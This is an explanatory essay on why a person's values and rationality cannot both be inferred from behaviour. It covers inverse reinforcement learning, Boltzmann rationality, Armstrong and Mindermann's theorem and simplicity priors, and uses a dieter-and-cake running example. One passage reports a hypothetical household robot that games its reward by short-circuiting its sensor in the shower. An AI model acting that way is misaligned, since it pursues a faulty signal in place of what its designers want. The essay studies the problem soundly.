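# Why values and rationality cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone

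## What does it mean to infer someone's values from what they do?

People act on what they want, but imperfectly, so learning a person's values by watching them also requires working out how they turn values into actions. When a woman on a diet eats a slice of cake at a party, one observer might conclude that she wants the cake more than she wants to lose weight, and another that the diet matters more to her but she gave in to temptation. Both explanations predict that she eats the cake, but they differ on what would be good for her. A host who accepts the first would save her a slice next time, while a host who accepts the second would leave the cake in the kitchen.

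Anyone who knew her a little would probably favour one reading, and might well be right. It is much harder to say what in her behaviour would justify that choice, or whether any amount of watching would be enough. Philosophers and economists encountered versions of this problem long ago. The sharpest recent statement of it comes from research on artificial intelligence, where people want to build programs that learn what someone wants from how they behave. The vocabulary below comes from that research.

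### States, rewards and planners

A *state* is a full description of a person's situation, which can include everything that has happened to her so far. An *action* is something she can do in that state. Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in every state, including states she will never reach. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is a function from states to actions, for example $\pi(\text{party, cake on offer}) = \text{eat}$.

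A *reward function* $R$ represents what she wants. It gives a number $R(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. These numbers are added up over time, so a bad morning can outweigh a pleasant evening. On the preference reading, eating the cake might score +2 at the party and −1 the next day, for a total of +1. On the lapse reading, eating it still scores +2 at the party, but breaking her diet brings −3 the next day, for a total of −1. Declining scores 0 on both readings.

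A *planner* connects the numbers to the behaviour. It is a function $p$ that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. On the preference reading, a planner that adds up the scores and picks the highest total leads the dieter to eat the cake, as she did. The lapse reading needs a different planner, for instance one that counts anything in the future at half its value. At the party, she then values the cake at $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which is more than 0, so she eats it. The two readings use different planners and different reward functions, but in each case $p(R) = \pi$.

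The division of behaviour into a planner and a reward function comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call a planner and a reward function that together yield the observed policy a *compatible pair*, or a *decomposition* of the policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues construct particular planners of this sort by changing the standard procedure for perfect planning one step at a time. One of their simulated people focuses on avoiding losses, and another cares about the best single moment of an experience instead of the sum of its moments.

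*Regret* measures how much value a policy loses compared with the best available policy for a given reward function. Write $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ for the total reward that someone can expect by following $\pi$ from state $s$, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ for the most that any policy could get. Then

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

On the lapse reading, the dieter gets −1 when she could have had 0, so her regret is 1, while on the preference reading it is 0. A *bias* is a departure from the best policy in the same direction every time, such as giving the future half weight, whereas noise varies in direction. Regret and bias both depend on the reward function, so until someone specifies what the dieter wants, there is no fact about how much she lost by eating the cake, and therefore none about whether she was biased.

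### Learning a reward function from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program finds a policy that scores well on it by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

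Inferring what people want can help predict what they would do in new situations. A program that only copies behaviour needs no theory of what anybody wants, but it is of little use in situations that its examples do not cover. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case from economics, which has its own version of these methods. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what drivers would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is on Google Maps, where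 Barnes and colleagues inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations built on the inferred preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The other reason to infer a person's values, rather than just copy her behaviour, is that she may not be very good at getting what she wants. For example, a commuter who hates hills may take a hilly route because she has never noticed the flat road one street over. A program that has inferred her dislike of hills can find the flat road, while a program that copies her will keep sending her up the hill. Christiano, an alignment researcher who posed a closely related problem called the "easy goal inference problem", points out that even a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only lets a machine imitate people. To do better than the person, the machine needs some account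 of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

Most work in the field takes that account ready-made. The simplest assumption is that the person is optimal: whatever she does is the best thing she could do, given her reward function. The usual softer assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

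Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how rational she is. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she approaches perfect rationality. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, and the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings also relies on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon et al., 2020) gives a decent argument for the model. It shows that if all we know about a person is that her choices fall short of the best by some average amount, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that adds no further assumption about how she chooses (technically, the one with maximum entropy), and $\beta$ falls as the shortfall grows.

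On the lapse reading, eating the cake is worth −1 to the dieter and declining it is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a probability of $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + 1)$, about 27 per cent, that she eats it. With $\beta = 3$, the probability falls to under 5 per cent.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. An observer who sees her eat cake at 27 parties out of 100 and assumes $\beta = 1$ calculates the log odds of declining, $\ln(73/27) \approx 1$, and concludes that declining is worth 1 more to her than eating. An observer who assumes $\beta = 2$ concludes that the difference is half as large. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value affects choices. Even in this mild form of the problem, then, the same behaviour fits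 both a more rational person with weaker wants and a less rational person with stronger ones.

Now suppose she eats cake at 90 parties out of 100. For any positive $\beta$, the formula makes the better option more probable, so she must prefer cake. The choice of formula has ruled out the lapse reading, because Boltzmann rationality allows for occasional mistakes but not, between two options, for a mistake that someone makes most of the time.

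People do make such mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a walker who plans a route past a doughnut shop without foreseeing that she will want to go in once she is close to it. Another walker with the same weakness foresees this and takes a longer route. If the plan the first walker made at home reflects what she wants, an observer who assumes her mistakes are only random will misread her every time she passes the shop. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A program that learned from those answers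 with a fixed $\beta$ would conclude that people prefer the wrong answer.

The size of this problem depends on how much the assumed planner differs from the real one. Ghosal and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that assuming too high a $\beta$ for an error-prone person leads to poor inferences about her rewards, while guessing low is fairly safe. Guessing low helps with noise but not with a steady bias. Laidlaw and Dragan make the general point in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if the formula cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer an unknown reward from behaviour alone.

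### Three kinds of ambiguity

Even if an observer knows for certain that a person is perfectly rational, many reward functions will fit her behaviour. Ng and Russell recognised this in early work on inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later distinguished ambiguity that does not matter from ambiguity that an experimenter can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann added a third kind, which does matter and which experiments cannot remove.

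Part of the ambiguity is harmless because it only concerns the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity. They also use the term for the fact that a reward function that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to choose one action over another. They therefore require correct answers only about agents (whoever or whatever is acting) that care about something.

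*Experimental* ambiguity arises because a single environment may not give a person the chance to show what she wants. Amin and Singh's example is an agent in a walled grid who always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Either only $x$ is rewarding, or another square, $y$, is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The agent would move the same way in both cases, so the experimenter moves the walls to tell them apart. In one new layout, the agent's path reveals that $y$ is rewarding. In another, the agent settles for $y$ when $x$ is eleven or more steps away and $y$ is four or fewer, which gives an idea of how rewarding $y$ is.

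Amin and Singh prove that this ambiguity goes away entirely if the experimenter can build any environment. Their procedure first has the agent choose directly between states until it has found the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, it offers the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and it adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The odds at which the agent switches determine the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Variety of environments also matters in practice. In their simulations on ten-by-ten grids, where the top reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5.

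All of this depends on the agent choosing optimally in every maze. Without that assumption, the gambles no longer give a definite measure of its values, because a strange answer may reflect an unusual preference or a mistake. The rest of this report is about this ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is.

More observation rules out some explanations, but fewer than one might hope. Suppose we ask the dieter a week ahead whether she wants a slice of cake reserved. On the lapse reading, the pleasure and the next day's loss are now both in the future, so she counts each at half, and because $1 - 1.5$ is negative, she says no. On the preference reading she should say yes. If she says no, the preference reading as it stood is wrong. But it can be repaired by supposing that she enjoys cake on impulse and gets little from planned cake, so that a planned slice is worth only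 0.5 to her, less than the 1 she loses the next day. She is then perfectly rational again, with slightly more particular tastes. A new experiment will call for a new repair, and some of the repairs will look silly to us but still fit the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy. The observer can then predict everything she will ever do, so further watching adds nothing, but the choice between compatible pairs of values and rationality is still open. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a simple example. A machine presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a second button instead. Pressing the switch again sends it back to the first. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is something like coercive brain surgery.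 It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or it may always do exactly what it wants, and the switch changes what that is.

One reader of the post objected that such a simple machine has no wants, just as a retractable pen has none, and the reader may be right about the machine. Armstrong replied that many human values behave in much the same way, because they are swayed by considerations that we are not sure have anything to do with value.

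Armstrong first raised the problem in this form in that post. He and Mindermann developed it into the paper they put online in 2017 and published in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

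## Why does any behaviour fit any set of values?

Take any policy and any reward function, however badly matched they look, and there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. This is Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper:

$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every reward function } R, \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi.$$

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), an early version of the paper. Let $p$ be the planner that returns the policy $\pi$ for every reward function $R$, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

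The theorem still holds if we exclude planners that ignore what a person wants. Let $p$ return the best policy for every reward function except $R$, and let it return $\pi$ for $R$. Someone with this planner would be perfectly rational if she wanted anything other than $R$. That would be a strange way for a mind to work, but if she does want $R$, nothing she does could reveal that her planner works this way. We don't know her reward function, and we never see what her planner would have done with a different one.

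Behaviour does constrain the planner a little. A planner that returns "always decline" for every reward function cannot belong to a woman who eats cake at parties. In general, her policy rules out every planner that never returns that policy, but it does not rule out any reward function.

### Explanations built from the behaviour itself

Anyone who has the dieter's policy can build some compatible pairs mechanically, without thinking about her as a person. These are called *degenerate pairs*. The *intended pair* is the one that people would judge a reasonable account of her values and biases. Suppose she eats cake at parties and declines it at home.

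The *indifferent planner* returns her policy no matter which reward function it receives, so we can pair it with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account she wants nothing, and she eats at parties and abstains at home much as a thermostat switches on and off.

The *greedy planner* picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward and ignores what happens afterwards. To make it fit, give her a reward for doing exactly what she does:

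$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In every state exactly one action scores 1, and the greedy planner picks it. A planner with perfect foresight would pick it too, because following $\pi$ collects 1 at every step, the most any policy could collect, and each departure from $\pi$ loses a point. Any behaviour is therefore perfectly rational under some set of values, even walking into a glass door, if that is what the person wanted to do.

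The *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function $-R_\pi$ gives −1 to whatever the dieter does and 0 to everything else. Together they fit her behaviour, but they imply that she hates everything she does, and does it because she always makes the worst available choice.

The anti-greedy pair comes from a general rule. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what $p$ would do, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

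$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and so whenever $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, $(-p, -R)$ fits it as well. This applies to the intended pair as much as to any other. On the lapse reading, the cake gave the dieter +2 at the party and −3 the next day, and she counted the future at half its value. The negated version gives her −2 at the party and +3 the next day. She dislikes the cake and would be delighted to have broken her diet, for a total of +1. Her planner flips these numbers, halves the future, arrives at the same 0.5 as before, and she eats. By the standard of these reversed wants she has done the best thing open to her, entirely by accident.

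Hardly anyone would believe that a real person wants the opposite of what they seem to pursue. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a single ordinary morning is enough to rule this out. The commenter had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, as a negated reward function implies they would prefer. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain. The commenter thought the test would discard many bad candidates at once, and I think this is plausible. But the test works only if we assume that people who want to stab themselves don't usually make sandwiches instead. This is a sensible assumption about planners, but it doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

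### Counting the planners

Even if behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, it might make some more probable than others. A small example shows when it does. The dieter has two states, party and home, and two actions, eat and decline. A policy fixes one action for each state, so there are four possible policies. Suppose we are considering three reward functions. If she wants cake anywhere, eating scores 1 in either state. If she wants it only in company, eating at the party and declining at home each score 1. If she wants it only in private, eating at home and declining at the party each score 1. Everything else scores 0.

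A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 3 reward functions, so there are $4^3 = 64$ planners. We observe that she eats at the party and declines at home. If she wants cake anywhere, her planner must assign the observed policy to that reward function, but it can assign any policy to the other two, which leaves $4 \times 4 = 16$ planners. Each of the other two reward functions also leaves 16 planners.

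| What she wants | Greedy planner: party, home | Anti-greedy planner: party, home | Planners that fit, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake anywhere | eat, eat | decline, decline | 16 |
| Cake only in company | eat, decline | decline, eat | 16 |
| Cake only in private | decline, eat | eat, decline | 16 |

An observer who considers all 64 planners equally likely therefore gives the observed policy a probability of 16/64, or one quarter, under each reward function. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the three reward functions by this same quarter, which then cancels. If the observer started with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, they stay the same after the observer has seen everything the dieter does. Excluding planners that ignore their input does not change this. There are 4 of them, one for each policy, and without them 15 of the remaining 60 planners, still a quarter, produce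 the observed policy from each reward function.

The observation does rule out 144 of the 192 pairs of planner and reward function. For instance, if she wants cake only in company, she isn't anti-greedy. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same pattern in the work of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose program inferred both rewards and biases fairly well. The program included only six planners, none of them anti-rational, yet some of its conclusions still left two possibilities open, such as that either the agent's choices are very noisy or the agent does not foresee its own temptations.

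Suppose the observer thinks people are usually sensible, and so puts half of the probability on the greedy planner and spreads the other half evenly over all 64 planners. The observed policy then has probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac58$ if she wants cake only in company, and $\tfrac18$ under each of the other two reward functions. Starting from equal odds on the three reward functions, the observer ends up 71 per cent confident that she wants cake only in company. Another observer who sees the same behaviour and reasons just as correctly, but puts the first half on the anti-greedy planner instead, ends up 71 per cent confident that she wants it only in private.

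### How badly could a helper do?

Suppose a program observes the dieter, chooses a policy and then acts on her behalf, perhaps in a different environment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy it chooses has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof only needs the fact that flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of every total. Let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get under $R$, and let $V$ be the total that the program's policy $\pi$ gets. Under $-R$, the policy gets $-V$, and the best available total is $-V_{\min}$. So

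$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_{\max} - V, \qquad \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V - V_{\min},$$

and the two add up to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ whatever the program does. One of them must be at least half of that gap. Choosing the $R$ with the largest gap gives the theorem, because that gap is also the largest regret that any policy can have. Theorem 1 then ensures that $R$ and $-R$ both fit what the program saw, so its observations cannot tell it which one to worry about.

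Suppose the program decides whether to serve her cake at each of ten parties, and that under $R$ each party with cake is worth +1 and each party without it −1. The best possible total is 10 and the worst is −10. If the program serves cake seven times, its total is 4, so its regret is 6 under $R$ and 14 under $-R$. The two regrets always add up to 20, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 10, which is what the program gets by serving cake five times. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example in which an agent moves between two states without knowing which one is valuable. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value whichever state is valuable.

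*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the bound for agents that receive faulty reward signals. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If the signal can be wrong in any way, then for every true reward between 0 and 1, the opposite reward (1 minus the true one) could have produced the same signals through a different fault. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the faulty one.

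An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper wrote that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, and asked what the new proof added. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the proof, because an unknown planner plays the same role in it as an unknown fault does in the earlier one, and advised them to put more emphasis on their argument about simplicity. The reviewer seems right about the mathematics. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe the two results as analogous and credit the earlier paper. They add the application to human behaviour, where the "fault" is a person's own irrationality.

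The bound is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including the negated one, $-R$, however unlikely that is. Someone who gives $-R$ a one-in-a-million chance can expect to do much better than half without contradicting the theorem, but their confidence comes from something other than the behaviour.

### Why more watching does not help

With most ambiguities about rewards, more varied evidence helps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one that arises even when the observer knows the planner exactly and has unlimited data from a single environment. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the rewards to

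$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. Behaviour stays the same. If $\Phi$ is 5 for the party and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then being at the party is worth 5 more and setting out for it is worth 4.5 less, which cancels exactly. So a woman who loves parties and hates the journey acts just like a woman who doesn't mind either.

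If the party moves next door, the two women may behave differently. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that when the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states (technically, when their transition matrices are linearly independent), the inferred rewards carry over to new environments, even if the observer never fully identifies the rewards. Like Amin and Singh's result about mazes, this proof assumes that the planner is known.

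When the planner is unknown, whatever the dieter does in a new environment could be explained by her planner as well as by her reward function. If we watch her in a hundred environments instead of one, we can put all of their states into a single list, and her policy becomes a longer table with one action for each state. Theorem 1 holds for a table of any length, and so does the counting argument, since each reward function still fits the same share of the planners. The proof also assumes that we know her complete policy, and real observers know much less than that.

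Armstrong and Mindermann simplify by assuming that a policy always takes the same action in the same state. They admit that this is a severe restriction, since it excludes people who learn, unless the state includes everything that has happened so far. They say that the results hold without it, and the proof of Theorem 1 supports this because it never uses the restriction.

### The comparison with Hume

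Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of a much older problem. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. *Hume, Plato, and the Impotence of Reason* quotes the passage, in which Hume says it "seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others". In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, a person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". Inferring her reward function from her behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected, and the planner is that connection.

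The comparison with the gap between "is" and "ought" is imperfect, because what someone wants is not the same as what ought to happen. A smoker may want a cigarette that he ought not to have, and whether he wants it seems to be an ordinary question about his psychology. The comparison works better for mistakes. To say that a dieter made a mistake by accepting cake from her host is to say that, given her own aims, she ought to have declined it, and her behaviour does not settle whether that is true. The theorem does not address the further step from her aims to what her host ought to do.

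The comparison with Hume also depends on how strong his claim was. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu says most interpreters think either that Hume ruled out only logical deductions from "is" to "ought", or that he raised difficulties which a good argument could overcome. Qu argues that Hume ruled out every kind of inference, by analogy with his argument about induction, which means drawing conclusions about the future from the past. If Hume was only concerned with deduction, then Armstrong and Mindermann's result goes further than his, since an observer who considers all planners equally likely does not get even weak evidence about what the dieter wants.

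Qu's analogy with induction fits the planner problem well. Experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, but if we assume that it will, we can learn a great deal from experience. Likewise, the observer who assumed that the dieter was probably greedy learned something about her wants from one party and one evening at home. For induction and other "no free lunch" results in computer science, people usually supply the missing assumption by treating simpler hypotheses as more likely.

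## Does preferring the simplest explanation pick out the right values?

Suppose the dieter has declined cake at 31 parties in a row. One rule that fits is that she always declines. Another is that she declines at the first 31 parties and eats at every party after that. For every rule that fits so far and predicts she will decline next time, another fits just as well and predicts she will eat, so an observer who treats all rules alike has learned nothing about the 32nd party. In practice we expect her to decline, because the first rule is simpler and nothing she has done gives us a reason to add the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a preference for simplicity gets round most no-free-lunch results, but they argue, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that it does not get round theirs.

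### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it:

$$K_L(x) = \min\{\,|q| : q \text{ is a program in language } L \text{ that outputs } x\,\}.$$

A string of a million nines has low complexity, because a short program can print 9 a million times. A million rolls of a ten-sided die have a complexity of about 3.3 million bits, because there is almost certainly no shorter way to produce them than to list them. We can also measure the complexity of a policy, or of a planner and a reward function together.

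Under a *simplicity prior*, the observer gives each hypothesis $x$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K_L(x)}$ before seeing any evidence, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. The rule that the dieter switches after 31 parties needs five bits for the number 31 and perhaps five more for the instruction to switch. That would make it ten bits longer than the rule that she always declines, so the observer would start out favouring the simpler rule by $2^{10}$, or 1024, to 1.

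Complexity depends on the programming language, but if a 1,000-bit program can translate between two languages, complexities in them differ by at most about 1,000 bits. For most purposes, that is small compared with the complexity of a person's complete policy. But under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a 1,000-bit difference changes the prior probability by a factor of $2^{1000}$, which can reverse any ranking between two hypotheses of similar length.

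In the party example, the prior only has to guide the observer until evidence arrives. If the dieter eats cake at the 32nd party, that disproves the rule that she always declines, however strongly the prior favoured it. But all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can favour one over another. Even after watching her for a lifetime, the observer will have the same odds between two compatible pairs that the simplicity prior gave at the start.

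### What the proof establishes

The proof concerns the degenerate pairs: the indifferent planner with a reward of zero, the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does, and the anti-greedy planner with a penalty for whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if at most $c$ more bits are enough to turn a program for any planner and reward function into a program for any of the degenerate pairs with the same behaviour, or for the original pair with both signs flipped.

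Proposition 7 says that in such a language every degenerate pair is within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair. To see why, take the shortest program for the simplest pair $(p^*, R^*)$, whatever that pair is. Run its planner on its reward function, and the result is the dieter's policy $\pi$. Then wrap the policy up as, for instance, an indifferent planner $p_\pi$ that always returns it. The extra instructions cost at most $c$ bits, so

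$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p^*, R^*) + c.$$

This holds even if the simplest pair is the intended one. The degenerate program then contains the intended pair, uses it to predict what she will do, and assigns her no preferences.

For any pair $(p, R)$, the complexity of $(-p, -R)$ is within $c$ bits of that of $(p, R)$ (Proposition 8). This is because flipping both signs takes only a short instruction, and flipping them again recovers the original pair.

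Simplicity can still tell the pairs apart unless $c$ is small, because the simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. The reward function that gives the dieter a point for whatever she does takes 24 characters in the programming language Python, assuming a program for her policy is already there: `lambda s,a:int(a==pi(s))`. At eight bits a character that is 192 bits, and a gap of that size would make one pair $2^{192}$ times as probable as the other, a number with 58 digits. A language eight times as compact would still need 24 bits, which gives a factor of nearly 17 million. Such gaps are negligible next to a policy that might take billions of bits to write down, but they can be decisive under the simplicity prior.

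Proposition 7 therefore leaves two possibilities open. If the intended pair is the simplest, the prior may favour it over the degenerate pairs by as much as $2^c$ to 1. If the intended pair is more than $c$ bits longer than the simplest one, the prior favours every degenerate pair over it.

Proposition 8 is a bigger problem for this preference, because the difference in complexity between a pair and its negation can be zero. On the lapse reading, the cake's rewards are 2 and −3, and the planner halves future rewards and picks the highest total. In the negated pair, the rewards are −2 and 3, and the planner picks the lowest total. Each list of rewards contains one minus sign, and `max` and `min` are equally long in Python, so the two programs written this way have exactly the same length. For a woman who spends most of her life avoiding pain, the wrong account could even be shorter, because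 listing her pains as positive numbers requires no minus signs. Combined with a planner that minimises the total, that list predicts her behaviour perfectly, but it implies that she loves pain and always fails to get it.

The anonymous NeurIPS reviewer who found little new in Armstrong and Mindermann's regret theorem also objected to the size of the constant $C$ in Theorems 7 and 8 of the submitted version, which had to satisfy several inequalities. Theorem 7 showed only that the three degenerate pairs were among roughly the simplest $2^{K(\pi)+4C}$ pairs. This is a weak result if $C$ is large, and the paper put no upper bound on $C$. Theorem 8 assumed that describing a person's policy and biases together takes over $5C$ bits more than describing the policy alone. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification and suspected that the 5 was chosen to make the proof work.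 After reading the reply to the reviews, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

The published version makes the constant $c$ a property of the language and now presents the claim about biases only as a conjecture, which seems the right response. The new propositions are true for any $c$, but how much they show depends on its value, which the reader still has to supply.

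### Why the intended pair might be more complex

Conjecture 9 is that the intended pair is not close to the simplest. The main reason to believe it is that the intended pair determines which of a person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are, in addition to what she does.

Suppose the dieter eats more cake when it comes on a larger plate, and more when the host baked it herself. These look alike in her policy, because in both cases a change in her circumstances changes how much she eats. Most of us would call the first a bias and the second politeness, or perhaps fondness for the host. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a bias is anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number people have just seen to pull their estimates and valuations towards it. In a later discussion, Armstrong compared anchoring with people's willingness to pay more for chocolate that tastes better, which isn't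 a mistake.

To make this precise, imagine a table $B$ that lists, for every state, how far the person's action falls short of the best one, given her reward function. For the indifferent and greedy pairs the table contains nothing but zeros, and for the anti-greedy pair it contains −1 everywhere. Either takes one short instruction to write down. For the intended pair the table is full of irregular entries, one pattern for anchoring, another for temptation, and so on. A program for the intended pair can produce both the policy and this table with little extra code, so

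$$K_L(\pi, B) \le K_L(p, R) + c'$$

for some small $c'$. If describing the policy and the table together takes many more bits than describing the policy alone, then the intended pair must be much more complex than the policy, and so more complex than the degenerate pairs, which are only slightly more complex than the policy.

Armstrong explained this with compressed files. Suppose two files are each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the second into the same picture and an extra picture that is large and detailed. If the extra picture is at least partly independent of the shared one, the second file has to be larger. The first file stands for a degenerate pair and the second for the intended one. The shared picture is the person's behaviour, and the extra picture is the table of biases.

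The argument depends on the word "independent". A large table can still have a short description if a short program can compute it from the policy. A million digits of $\pi$ look irregular, but they add almost nothing to the complexity of a program that can already calculate them. So the conjecture depends on whether a short rule can identify a person's mistakes from her behaviour. People seem to do this for one another with little effort, but Armstrong argues that the rule only feels short because we come equipped with a *theory of mind*, the ability to understand other people's beliefs and wants. He compared this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find effortless, like recognising a face, are often very hard to program.

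Armstrong and Mindermann also support the conjecture with cross-cultural evidence. This evidence can support it only where people in two cultures behave alike and we would still say that one of them is making a mistake and the other is not. The intended pairs then have to include information that is not in the behaviour. Where the people behave differently, the difference is already part of their policies, so the degenerate pairs include it without any added complexity.

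One possible short rule is to believe what the dieter says about herself when calm. Her complete policy includes what she would say if someone asked her, on a calm morning, which of her choices she regarded as mistakes, so a program that knew the policy could look up her answers. A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper similarly argued that people say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now instead of watching TV", and that such remarks seem to carry information about where values end and biases begin. Armstrong replied that a remark is one more piece of behaviour, and that treating it as true is an additional assumption. He is right, so the dieter's remarks cannot prove the intended pair correct. But the conjecture is about length, and the assumption is short. If it gave roughly the right table, the intended pair would be only modestly longer than the policy.

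Even if the intended pair is only modestly longer than a degenerate one, the prior can overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pair. Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's policy takes a million bits, and 50 more turn it into a degenerate pair. If the rule for interpreting her mistakes takes 500 bits, the intended pair takes 1,000,500 bits, and the prior favours the degenerate pair by $2^{450}$ to 1, a number with 136 digits. The intended pair wins only if the shortest program for her behaviour already computes it from her values and biases. Ten bits might then be enough to label which component is which, so the intended pair would take 1,000,010 bits and the prior would favour it by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, to 1.

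### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, known mostly for forecasting AI progress, argued that the paper gives no good reason to reject this last possibility. His Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is that no program producing a person's behaviour is shorter than the intended pair. Proposition 7 is compatible with this hypothesis, since the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one.

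He considered three reasons for thinking the intended pair complex and found none convincing. The first is that the pair is complicated, but what matters is whether it is more complicated than every other way of generating the behaviour, and human behaviour is complicated too. The second is that the pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, because many programs print the same string and specifying one of them takes more information than specifying the string. The third is that economists and philosophers have long searched for a good account of human values without finding one, but physicists have not finished their search either, and nobody concludes that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

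Kokotajlo's objection centred on physics. A physical theory has laws $L$ and initial conditions $C$, which together produce everything that happens: $L(C) = E$. This has the same form as $p(R) = \pi$, and it also has degenerate solutions. The universe might have begun as an empty void, with the single law "$E$ happens". Or the initial conditions might be the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Both theories can be written using the simplest program for $E$, so both are nearly as simple as the simplest pair of laws and conditions. Kokotajlo thought that if the argument about values worked, it would equally show that simplicity cannot find the laws of physics. Few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on the basis of such an argument.

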